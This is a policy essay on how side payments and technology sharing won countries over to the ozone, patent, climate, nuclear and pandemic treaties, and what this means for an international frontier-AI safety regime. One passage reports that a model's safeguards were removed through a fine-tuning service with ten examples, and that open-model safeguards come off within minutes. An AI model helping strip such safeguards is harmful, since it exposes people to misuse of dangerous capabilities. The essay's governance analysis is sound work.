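The Fund pays what the treaty calls agreed incremental costs. Suppose an Indian refrigerator factory has to replace $2 million of equipment, spend $200,000 on patents and designs and $100,000 on retraining, and will save $300,000 on materials. After deducting the savings, its agreed cost is $2 million. The rules also favour the cheapest effective method, and the Fund leaves out the share of a company that foreigners own. Because the rules allowed a recipient only its costs, it could not hold out for a share of what the ozone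 layer was worth to everyone. This probably explains why donors were willing to pool their money despite the problem that Bayer and Urpelainen describe.

India and other developing countries also wanted technology, but the text on that was much weaker. Rich countries agreed to take "every practicable step" to see that the best substitutes reached developing countries on fair terms, which is close to the wording that achieved so little in the climate convention. One delegate from a developing country complained that rich governments could write laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. The difference from the climate convention was that the Fund could buy the patents and designs, so companies only had to be willing to sell.

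The new text made developing countries' duties depend on the money and technology they received, much as Article 4.7 of the climate convention later did. It also let a country that has done all it can, but still cannot comply because support fell short, notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, where they can reject a weak excuse, and nobody can start compliance proceedings against the country before then. Developing countries also got half the seats on the Fund's executive committee, where a contested decision needs a majority of both developing and developed countries.

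The Montreal Protocol's trade bans penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from January 1990 and stop exporting to them from January 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. Each new member therefore shrank the market left for countries outside. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models how one country's decision to join can speed up or delay the decisions of others. Without a trade ban, new members can make joining less attractive, since countries outside benefit from the cleaner atmosphere without joining.

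At the end of the London meeting, the delegates of India and China said that the amended text met many of developing countries' concerns and promised to recommend it at home. Neither country joined at once. One non-member had pointed out that the Fund was only a temporary arrangement until the end of 1993, which gave countries a reason to doubt that they would receive the promised money. India joined in June 1992, about six months before members had to stop selling CFCs to non-members.

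Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason China and India joined, though only in combination with the trade bans. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from *Inside Climate News*, gives the two equal weight in India's case, saying that India's potential market was shrinking while treaty members offered it money. Nobody can separate the two effects with confidence, because the payments and bans reached both countries at nearly the same time. The payments probably mattered more, since both governments had spent years demanding them, but without the bans India could have waited for a better offer.

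### Money spent and chemicals phased out

By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had allocated $4.5 billion, or about $125 million a year, to address a global problem, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) reports 10,363 projects in 144 countries, 87 per cent of them complete. India's page at the Ozone Secretariat, the office that serves the treaty, lists $344.9 million in support from the Fund.

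The Fund spends part of its money on a small ozone office in each government and on training customs officers and refrigeration technicians. So countries that struggle to write a proposal for the Green Climate Fund had someone whose job was to deal with the ozone treaty.

Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and no climate or patent commitment has had a comparable result.

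There has been some cheating. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman point to a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, which other scientists traced to China in 2019. Air measurements revealed the rise, which official reports had not shown, and emissions fell after China cracked down on illegal producers. A similar gap remains for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants release as a by-product, and governments have so far only encouraged one another to share measurements. Despite the treaty's popularity, they also failed in November 2026 to agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations, many of which would be in the Global South.

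Members' later decisions are the best evidence that payment can win support for stricter rules. In 2007 developing countries agreed to end most use of HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes, ten years earlier than planned in return for stable and sufficient funding. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC replacements that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Five African countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, had not.

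The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets, and that the Fund has approved $174.5 million for 91 countries' initial plans, or about $1.9 million each. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* gives most of the credit to a future ban on trade with non-members, which makes ratifying worthwhile for every country once enough others have ratified. Kigali again combined money with a trade ban, but by 2016 developing countries had also seen the Fund pay for 25 years, so they must have thought payment much more likely than they did in 1990.

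Payment is now getting harder to secure. In November 2026 governments agreed a budget of $695 million for the next three years, but only $360 million of it is new money, with the rest left over from the last round. Without adjusting for inflation, that is the least new money in any round since 1994, below the previous low of $400 million. Experts had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported. Donors can fairly reply that the Fund had not spent what it already had. But the joining condition would also lead us to expect a cut once nearly every country has signed, and most of the HFC reductions in developing countries are still to come.

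The problem was also unusually easy to solve with money. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and one of the largest, Du Pont, quickly found substitutes it could sell, after complaining that finding them would be costly and unrealistic. Refrigerator owners did not care which gas was inside. Pfluger concludes that few other problems will have both such a cheap substitute and such an effective threat. Members could also follow different timetables. This mattered because, as Gilligan shows, the trade-off between having many members and having demanding rules arises mainly when all members must adopt the same policy.

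### Why countries accepted TRIPS

Almost every developing country in the WTO accepted the patent agreement, but its promise of technology transfer probably had little to do with that. Negotiators offered the WTO agreements as a single package, so a country that wanted the trade rules had to accept the patent rules too. The package also included an end to the quotas that limited developing countries' clothing exports, and better market access for farm goods. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the older trade agreement, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guarantee of equal treatment in the two largest markets.

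The United States had already punished countries for weak patent laws. In 1988 it put 100 per cent tariffs on $39 million of Brazilian goods, and in 1992 it withdrew duty-free treatment from about $60 million of Indian exports. For countries like these, X was large. With X at 8 in the earlier example, a country would join even if it knew the promised payment would never come.

The exemption kept the cost of joining TRIPS low for the least developed countries for decades. Moon suggests that Article 66.2 may have been included because these countries potentially had the most to lose from the agreement in the long run.

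Trade pressure got developing countries to sign the TRIPS agreement and, in time, brought a good deal of compliance, including India's patents on medicines. It did not win their support for stricter rules, and they have spent most of the years since trying to loosen the agreement, from the 2001 declaration on public health to the pandemic waiver. Rich countries that wanted longer or stronger protection generally had to negotiate separate trade deals and offer further market access in return.

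### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, even though the technology and much of the money promised since 1992 had not arrived. Nobody penalises a government for missing the target it has set itself, so C is close to zero and almost any S is enough. Membership therefore shows very little about whether governments believed the promises of support. The real bargaining moved to the pledges. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted new ones, according to a UNFCCC draft.

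Many developing countries' pledges have two parts, a smaller cut that the government will make by itself and a larger one that depends on outside help. Pieter Pauw and colleagues found in a 2020 study that about four in five first-round pledges were at least partly conditional, usually on money, technology or training. The share may be different in the latest round. UNEP's recent assessments suggest that the unconditional pledges would bring world emissions in 2030 a few per cent below their 2019 level, and that adding the conditional ones would increase the cut to about a tenth.

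A conditional pledge is hard to interpret, because a government has an incentive to overstate how much help it needs. In 2015 India pledged to get 40 per cent of its power capacity from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and cheap international finance. It reached that share in 2021, nine years early, mostly because solar panels had become cheap. It then raised the target to 50 per cent, kept the condition, and reached the new level in 2025. India received some foreign finance, but the fall in the cost of solar panels helped far more than transfers from abroad.

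Other conditions are more serious. Few governments would build a sea wall or close a working coal plant early on their own, and a country that borrows at 15 per cent cannot treat solar power as India does. Donors struggle to tell the two kinds of country apart because their pledges look alike on paper. The ozone fund dealt with this by checking costs factory by factory, but nobody does that for climate pledges.

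There is little direct evidence that finance makes countries more ambitious. Donors tend to choose governments that were already keen, so a simple comparison of paid and unpaid countries would overstate the effect of the money. Recipients may also write their pledges to attract donors. The clearest attempts to buy ambition are the energy partnerships that a group of rich countries offered to a few coal-burning economies starting in 2021.

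Indonesia's deal is the best example. In November 2022 it agreed to cap power-sector emissions at 290 million tonnes in 2030 and to get 34 per cent of its electricity from renewables by then, in return for $20 billion, half public and half private. The cap was tighter than Indonesia's earlier plans, so the offer changed what the government would promise. But most of the public money was in loans, the first investment plan left out the coal plants that factories run for their own use, and the United States withdrew from the deal in March 2025. South Africa's case is less clear, because it tightened its 2030 target two months before its $8.5 billion deal was announced, although talks with donors had probably begun by then.

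Finance seems able to persuade countries to set stricter targets. It has done less to close coal plants, partly because so little of it has arrived. Under the ozone treaty, funding and ambition rose together over decades, but after the money had started to arrive.

### Which features hold for frontier AI

A few companies in two countries build frontier models, just as a few chemical companies made CFCs, so a small group of governments could start a treaty that covers most of the danger. Other countries could then join on easier timetables. Many would be like Ghana in 1989, which had no industry to close and could join at low cost, and they might need little payment beyond help with administration.

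Officials could calculate what that help would cost. A government needs money for salaries, training and some equipment to inspect data centres, license chip imports and report incidents, and the ozone offices are a good model for funding this. If 100 countries each received $1.9 million, the average for the first Kigali plans, the total would be about $190 million. AI offices might cost several times as much and still be cheap for the countries that want the rules.

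The larger cost to a country that agrees never to train certain models is the loss of an industry it does not yet have, and nobody can say whether that industry would have been worth billions or nothing. Engineers could estimate the cost of converting India's CFC factories because the factories already existed. A fund that reimbursed only agreed incremental costs would not cover the loss that India or Brazil might care about most.

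Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the chemicals that replaced CFCs. A safer gas could cool a refrigerator as well as a CFC, but the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as skill in biology or in finding software flaws, are often the ones that make it useful. The closest thing to a substitute is access to a tested model that somebody else controls, which is the kind of dependence India objected to in 1990. The nuclear treaty similarly offered civilian technology in return for giving up weapons, and it had to manage the overlap between civilian and military uses. Du Pont could profit from the CFC rules by selling the replacement. AI companies might profit if AI rules kept out untested competitors, but that would make developing countries more suspicious of them.

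Donors could also expect their payments to the Fund to end when the chemicals were gone, and the London text justified the Fund partly on the grounds that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". AI safety duties have no end date, and their cost would change with every generation of models. Parliaments would find an open-ended bill harder to accept, which lowers p for the countries relying on the money.

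A trade ban would also be weaker. The obvious penalty is to deny non-members advanced chips, but hospitals and banks use the same chips, China offers an alternative, and nobody can take back downloaded open-weight models. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must enforce both joining and complying, and warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. It proposes separate climate agreements for individual gases instead. The equivalent for AI might be a narrow ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, with a penalty that members would actually apply.

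The countries that paid the most under the ozone treaty wanted it to succeed. Rich governments had seen the evidence of the ozone hole, their voters feared skin cancer, and the United States agreed to pay a quarter of the first budget. The American government now rejects global governance of AI, and other rich countries would struggle to replace both its money and its control over chips. China could pay, but it has not asked for anything like safety inspections in return.

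Finally, governments would judge an AI offer by what happened to earlier ones. Moon counted the programmes under Article 66.2 partly to show how far countries should trust similar offers of technology in exchange for concessions. If broken climate and patent promises led a government to put p at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the side payment in the first example above would have to double from 20 to 40 to win its signature.

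## Can frontier AI be shared without spreading its dangers?

Solar panels can't be turned into weapons, and a donor that gives them away, or shares the recipe for a malaria drug, may lose some sales but does not make the climate or the disease worse. Frontier AI is harder to share because the skills that make a model useful can also make it dangerous, and a safety regime would try to keep dangerous models, and the means of building them, away from people who might misuse them.

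Nuclear technology raised this problem first. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and the physicists who run it have some of the skills that a weapons programme needs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest precedent for sharing a dangerous technology in return for inspection.

### The nuclear bargain

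The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material. In return, the five agreed to pursue disarmament. Under Article IV, every member kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agreed to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The inspections had detailed rules, but the exchange had no amounts or dates, so it too was an obligation of conduct.

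The IAEA helps poorer members mainly through its technical cooperation programme. It sends experts and equipment and trains local staff, often for work unrelated to electricity, such as treating cancer, breeding crops and finding groundwater. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilised with radiation. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford 2018), a speech given in Vienna by an American assistant secretary of state, presented this work as the developing world's benefit from the non-proliferation regime.

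Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues but fund technical cooperation mostly through voluntary contributions. These have come to roughly €90 million a year, or around €600,000 for each of about 150 countries. Developing countries have long asked for "sufficient, assured and predictable" funding, almost the same words they use about the Climate Technology Centre. Politics also affects who gets help. Countries that disagree with the United States on policy have been more likely to receive it when they sat on the agency's board or had just made large nuclear concessions, which suggests the programme works partly as a side payment.

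Export controls caused a second complaint. Canada had given India a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. In 1974 India, which never joined the NPT, used plutonium from that reactor in a nuclear test. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for sales. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reports that from 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied, and that the group adopted the same condition in 1992.

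The United States has been strictest about enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium, because both can produce material for a bomb. In the 1970s it blocked or restricted sales of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. It has also sought agreements in which partners give up making nuclear fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) examines this policy. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up fuel-making in 2009, then bought four South Korean reactors that run on imported fuel.

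According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, the states without nuclear weapons had accepted discrimination over weapons but not "double discrimination", a second inequality in peaceful technology. Their complaint gained force in 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 condition. India could then buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty, and a country that had signed and complied could reasonably ask what it had gained.

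The suppliers have a fair defence on fuel-making, since Miller notes that enrichment and reprocessing are hard to justify economically for a country with a few reactors. Most poor countries also lacked the money and electricity grids for any reactor, which an export licence would not have provided. But the suppliers wrote the rules among themselves, much as a club of AI producers would, and the Congolese foreign minister's objection to standards written elsewhere applies to both.

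### Did civil help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested the bargain with data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

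Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid programme, which earlier research had left out. They found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, the chain of work from mining uranium to handling used fuel. If these findings are right, the civil nuclear help offered as a reward for joining the treaty made it harder to enforce. But a country that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help, which may explain part of the link.

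Miller asked the narrower question of whether nuclear power stations lead to weapons. Twenty-eight countries had power programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Countries without a working power reactor had a 0.25 per cent chance a year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.17 per cent for countries that had one. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, to 0.20 per cent without a reactor and 0.51 per cent with one. But the 0.51 per cent figure comes from about four countries, one of them Iran, which had already stopped building its reactor when its weapons programme began.

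Rich industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build weapons, so Miller allowed for wealth and industry. After that adjustment, the odds of seeking a bomb were 40 per cent higher in countries with reactors built or under construction, but this could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds about sevenfold. Power programmes also did little to help countries finish a bomb. Of the 17 countries that have tried since 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. With so few cases, Miller's study rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

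Miller gives two reasons why the effect might be small. A power programme attracts inspectors and spies, who may notice a weapons programme alongside it. It also makes a country depend on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 ran nuclear power stations. A secret programme avoids both problems. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected Iraq to need a foreign reactor to build a bomb. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely in secret and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

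Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation can slow a developing country's weapons work, partly because scientists who make foreign contacts can leave for better jobs. Kroenig was one of Fuhrmann's critics in the exchange *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In separate work, he has found that transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs raise the risk of proliferation.

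The researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they studied different kinds of nuclear assistance. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. The researchers agree that technology for making bomb material is dangerous to share. The evidence of danger is much weaker for power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection, and sterilising tsetse flies with radiation does not teach anyone to enrich uranium.

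### Five forms of AI sharing

AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make sharing riskier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It notes critics' objections that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One example is inspection by counting material. The IAEA can weigh a country's uranium, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and no inspector can count the copies.

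Even so, the nuclear studies suggest ranking forms of sharing by how close each comes to the dangerous capability and by whether the giver can withdraw what was shared.

| What the giver shares | Dangerous capability it passes on | Can the giver withdraw it? | Independence for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications, such as an app that identifies crop diseases | Very little | Yes, if the app runs on the giver's servers | Little |
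| Hosted access to a general model | Whatever the safeguards let through | Yes, at once | Some, since local companies can build products on it |
| Local compute | None by itself, but enough chips can train a model | Cloud time, yes; chips in the country, no | Considerable |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do, once someone removes its safeguards | No | High for using AI, low for building the next model |
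| Training know-how | The ability to make new models, given enough chips | No | Highest |

The order is only a rough guide, since the weights of a weak model are safer to share than a data centre full of the best chips. The risk also depends on what people can already get, so sharing the weights of a model no more capable than one already on the internet adds almost no danger.

Hosted access still carries risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers adjust a model with extra training. The experiment used ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. A customer can also train a cheaper model on a better one's answers and keep it. A company can limit both problems by restricting fine-tuning and monitoring for unusual use, an approach Dennis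 and colleagues call structured access. But these limits also make the service less useful to, for example, a company in Lagos that wants to adapt the model to Yoruba.

With local compute, quantity matters most. A health ministry can run a translation model on far too few chips to train a frontier model. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host large public cloud data centres, and that only 30 of these offer the chips that AI needs. A modest cluster in each of the other countries would help local programmers a lot and add little risk. For larger clusters, Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify what customers are running and refuse to train a forbidden model. If recipients housed the chips themselves, the giver would need inspectors or on-chip controls to do the same.

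Sharing some technologies makes the giver safer. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites. Dennis and colleagues propose similar sharing of AI that detects outbreaks or defends against cyberattacks, which would also meet developing countries' demand for protection. Cyber defence tools are harder to share safely because attackers can use them to find the same flaws that engineers want to fix. Scanning a country's power grid as a service and reporting only to its operator would be safer than giving the country a copy of the tool.

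### What the giver can take back

Hosted access is safer for the giver than handing over a model's weights, because the company hosting the model can cut off a user who asks for help with a weapon. But hosted access also leaves the recipient dependent and open to political pressure.

In May 1974, five days after India's nuclear test, an American government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the things that could help the United States keep its influence over foreign nuclear programmes. India relied on the United States to fuel its American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, under a 1963 agreement. After the 1978 law, the United States would continue supplying fuel only if India opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 France took over the supply.

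The United States lost India's trust when it withdrew its supply. Another supplier was willing to step in, so the withdrawal did not change India's policy. Chinese AI companies could likewise supply a country that lost access to American models. India's experience also explains why a government might pay more for a worse model that it can keep.

The United Arab Emirates has reduced the problem without making its own fuel by signing contracts with several foreign companies, so no single one can easily shut down its reactors. A country could do something similar with AI by buying hosted access from two or three companies and writing its software so that it can switch between them. It could also keep the weights of an older, well-tested model on local chips as a backup. This combination passes on no new dangerous capability and protects the recipient against the worst effects of a cut-off, but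 it doesn't help the recipient build frontier models at home.

### Sharing and the race

Sharing can also change which countries try to build frontier AI. In 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled a technology race between rival states that combines features of an arms race and a patent race, in which the first to succeed takes most of the prize. Each competitor gains by moving fast, but haste raises the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. According to Hatz, the model suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. A country that is far behind may not bother to compete, but Dennis and colleagues explain that shared technology could narrow the gap enough to draw it into the race.

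Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not from the model, that winning the race is worth 100 to a lagging country and competing costs 15. If its chance of winning is 10 per cent, its expected gain is 10, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. If shared chips and know-how raise its chance to 30 per cent, its expected gain rises to 30, and it enters. Two countries are then cutting corners on safety.

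Other kinds of sharing work in the opposite direction. If the leader promised the laggard benefits worth 20 for staying out, the laggard would do better to accept than to compete for an expected profit of 15. Money, finished applications and hosted access leave the loser of the race better off, while training know-how and large amounts of compute make the laggard more likely to win. But the laggard has to believe the promise. If it sees only an even chance of receiving the 20, staying out is worth 10 to it, and it will compete.

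In the model, sharing even safety techniques can increase total risk, because competitors may respond to a technique that makes each system safer by releasing less mature systems sooner. Drivers who feel safer sometimes drive faster, though seldom fast enough to cancel out the benefit of a seat belt. Nobody knows how large the effect would be for AI.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on how AI companies or governments behave. It also applies to few developing countries. The United Arab Emirates already has companies pursuing frontier AI, and India might one day. Chad has almost no chance of winning such a race, with or without help, so the danger of drawing it in is no reason to refuse it a computing centre.

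### The case against withholding

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that withholding the weights of dangerous models could make the world less safe, even though published models are hard to take back. Most developing countries can't train a frontier model, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Open-weight models let these countries use and adapt advanced AI on ordinary equipment. If governments restricted the models and offered nothing in their place, people would turn to smugglers, unsupervised copies and suppliers outside Western rules, and nobody could monitor what they did.

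As evidence, Gomes cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 while working under American chip restrictions. Gomes also notes that by the end of that year American prosecutors had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and that 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity managers surveyed suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

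This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made things worse. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, so the smuggled chips were worth little more than a thousandth of one year's sales. Other networks exist, but smuggling would have to be many times larger to cancel out the effect of the controls. The survey covers office workers who use public chatbots against company policy, which has little to do with whether a developing country can download a model.

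The case for restriction is also strong for the most serious harms. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. That would matter most for a model able to guide an attacker through making a pathogen. Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce risk where capabilities are extreme, and claims only that the reduction depends on offering a supervised alternative.

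Gomes prefers building checks into AI chips. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report at intervals to an oversight body, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. Regional organisations such as the African Union could do the checking, so that rich countries would not control it alone. This could let governments share compute widely and still notice if somebody used it to train a forbidden model. But the strongest versions need new chips, so existing chips would keep running without checks for years, and small models on laptops would not be checked at all. Gomes also admits that a government could use such controls to hurt commercial rivals or suppress dissent, and proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

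The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends on how far open-weight models trail the best ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest models on the market, and the leading companies have more powerful unreleased models. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore delays the spread of a capability by months. The delay can still be valuable if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find, or if laboratories use it to improve their screening of dangerous orders.

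The short lag also makes hosted access a weaker reward for accepting safety rules. A regime could change that by persuading Chinese companies to stop publishing their most capable models. Developing countries would then lose access that they now have without signing anything, and they would have good reason to ask for compensation before agreeing to the rules.

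## How could an AI benefit-sharing commitment be made to hold?

A government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors in return for computing time can learn from how earlier technology-transfer promises failed. The promises did not bind the companies that owned the technology, donors cut their pledges without penalty, and nobody had the authority to rule that too little had been delivered. Negotiators could write a commitment that avoids each of these failures, although every fix has its own weakness. Negotiators of a pandemic treaty are already trying some of these fixes.

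### Binding the companies

Governments have two main ways to make a company share the benefits of its AI. The first is to attach conditions to a licence. The United States could forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence, and grant one only to companies that set aside, say, 1 per cent of their computing time for developing countries. India could attach a similar condition to selling in its market. The second is a contract that the company signs with an international organisation and an arbitrator can enforce. A contract can survive a change of government, whereas a licence lasts only as long as the government wants it to, but the company needs a reason to sign a contract.

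The World Health Organization (WHO) already uses contracts for influenza. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011. Vaccine makers that receive flu samples now sign contracts promising part of their output in a pandemic, commonly about 10 per cent, and manufacturers together owe $28 million a year towards the WHO's flu work. No flu pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises.

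The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, extends this idea to any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences and get a share of the resulting products. Under Article 12 (World and Japan Database, 2025), each "participating manufacturer" would have to give the WHO rapid access in a pandemic emergency to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it makes them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to supply 10 million, at least 5 million of them free.

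This commitment is far more definite than those in the climate convention or TRIPS, because it specifies a quantity, a trigger and a contract. But 20 per cent is only a target, and the word "participating" leaves room for a company to stay out. The contracts must also include options for training, joint research and licences to manufacturers in developing countries, but no amounts are specified. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), the fixed share was one of developing countries' key requests, and the last dispute was over whether technology transfer should be strictly voluntary. The text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse.

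The Pandemic Agreement's benefit-sharing system does not exist yet, because governments left the details to an annex they have been negotiating since July 2025. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two competing designs. African governments want the countries that provide samples to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several levels of access.

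Both designs include binding contracts. They differ on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts, as more than 80 states proposed in December 2025, or only minimum terms for the WHO to build on. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and push users to avoid the system. Their warning is reasonable, since a laboratory that has only read a virus's sequence may never sell a product. But the obligations could start when a product goes on sale, which would spare most researchers.

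Developing countries have refused to leave the terms for later. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 talks called for standard contracts. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach", and Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. In November Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan, 2026). Governments still aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), and the whole Pandemic Agreement is on hold until they do.

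Drug companies have a reason to sign, because they want the samples quickly and legally. An AI developer needs less from developing countries, mainly customers, sites for data centres, and text and speech in their languages. A contract for sharing AI would therefore probably need a market rule behind it, such as a requirement that companies sign before they can sell to government offices. A large market such as India could enforce that rule alone, but a small one such as Togo would need its neighbours to adopt it too.

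### Money by formula

The ozone treaty assigned each donor a fixed share of the cost, which made missed payments easy to trace, but parliaments still had to approve the money each year. A formula that tied contributions to AI companies' income could avoid that yearly vote.

The best-known version is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. A company gives up little by promising early, when no company knows whether it will be the one to pay, and it earns goodwill in the meantime. The proposal's illustrative scale works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each slice of profit. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

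| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, roughly $11 billion on the second slice and $160 billion on the third. A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing, and only a handful of companies have ever made a larger profit.

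The clause is insurance against one company capturing much of the world economy, but it is a poor way to pay for a safety regime that starts in 2027. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge, and OpenAI also lost money that quarter. The company that gets the windfall may also never have signed the clause.

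A levy on revenue would bring in money at once. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune, and OpenAI's was a reported $10 billion, according to TNW's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate their combined revenue would be $108 billion a year, and a 1 per cent levy would raise $1.08 billion. Donors have paid the Green Climate Fund $24.7 billion since 2015, or about $2.1 billion a year, so the levy would raise about half as much as all the Fund's donors together.

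If 100 countries shared the levy equally, each would get $10.8 million a year. If an advanced AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that would pay for about 490 chips running all year. Those chips could run a national translation service and support a good deal of university research, but would be far too few to train a frontier model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell partly through cloud companies, and they may not count that revenue in the same way. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted OpenAI's partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. At 1 per cent, the choice of method would change OpenAI's bill by $200 million a year. The rules would have to pick one base, and the price the final customer pays is probably the hardest to manipulate.

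A revenue levy also falls on companies that are losing money. It would have cost Anthropic $170 million in the third quarter, on top of an operating loss of $567 million. Companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, so the levy should exempt sales in the poorest countries. Income from the levy would rise and fall with the AI market, much as the Adaptation Fund's income fell with the price of carbon credits, so a fund that relied on it would need a reserve for bad years.

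Politicians could also divert the money. France has charged a levy on airline tickets since 2006 and has used some of the proceeds to support Unitaid, an agency that widens access to medicines in poor countries. Airlines have tolerated the levy, but the French parliament still decides how much goes abroad. A levy that companies paid directly to an international fund under contract would be harder to divert, but companies would be harder to persuade to accept it.

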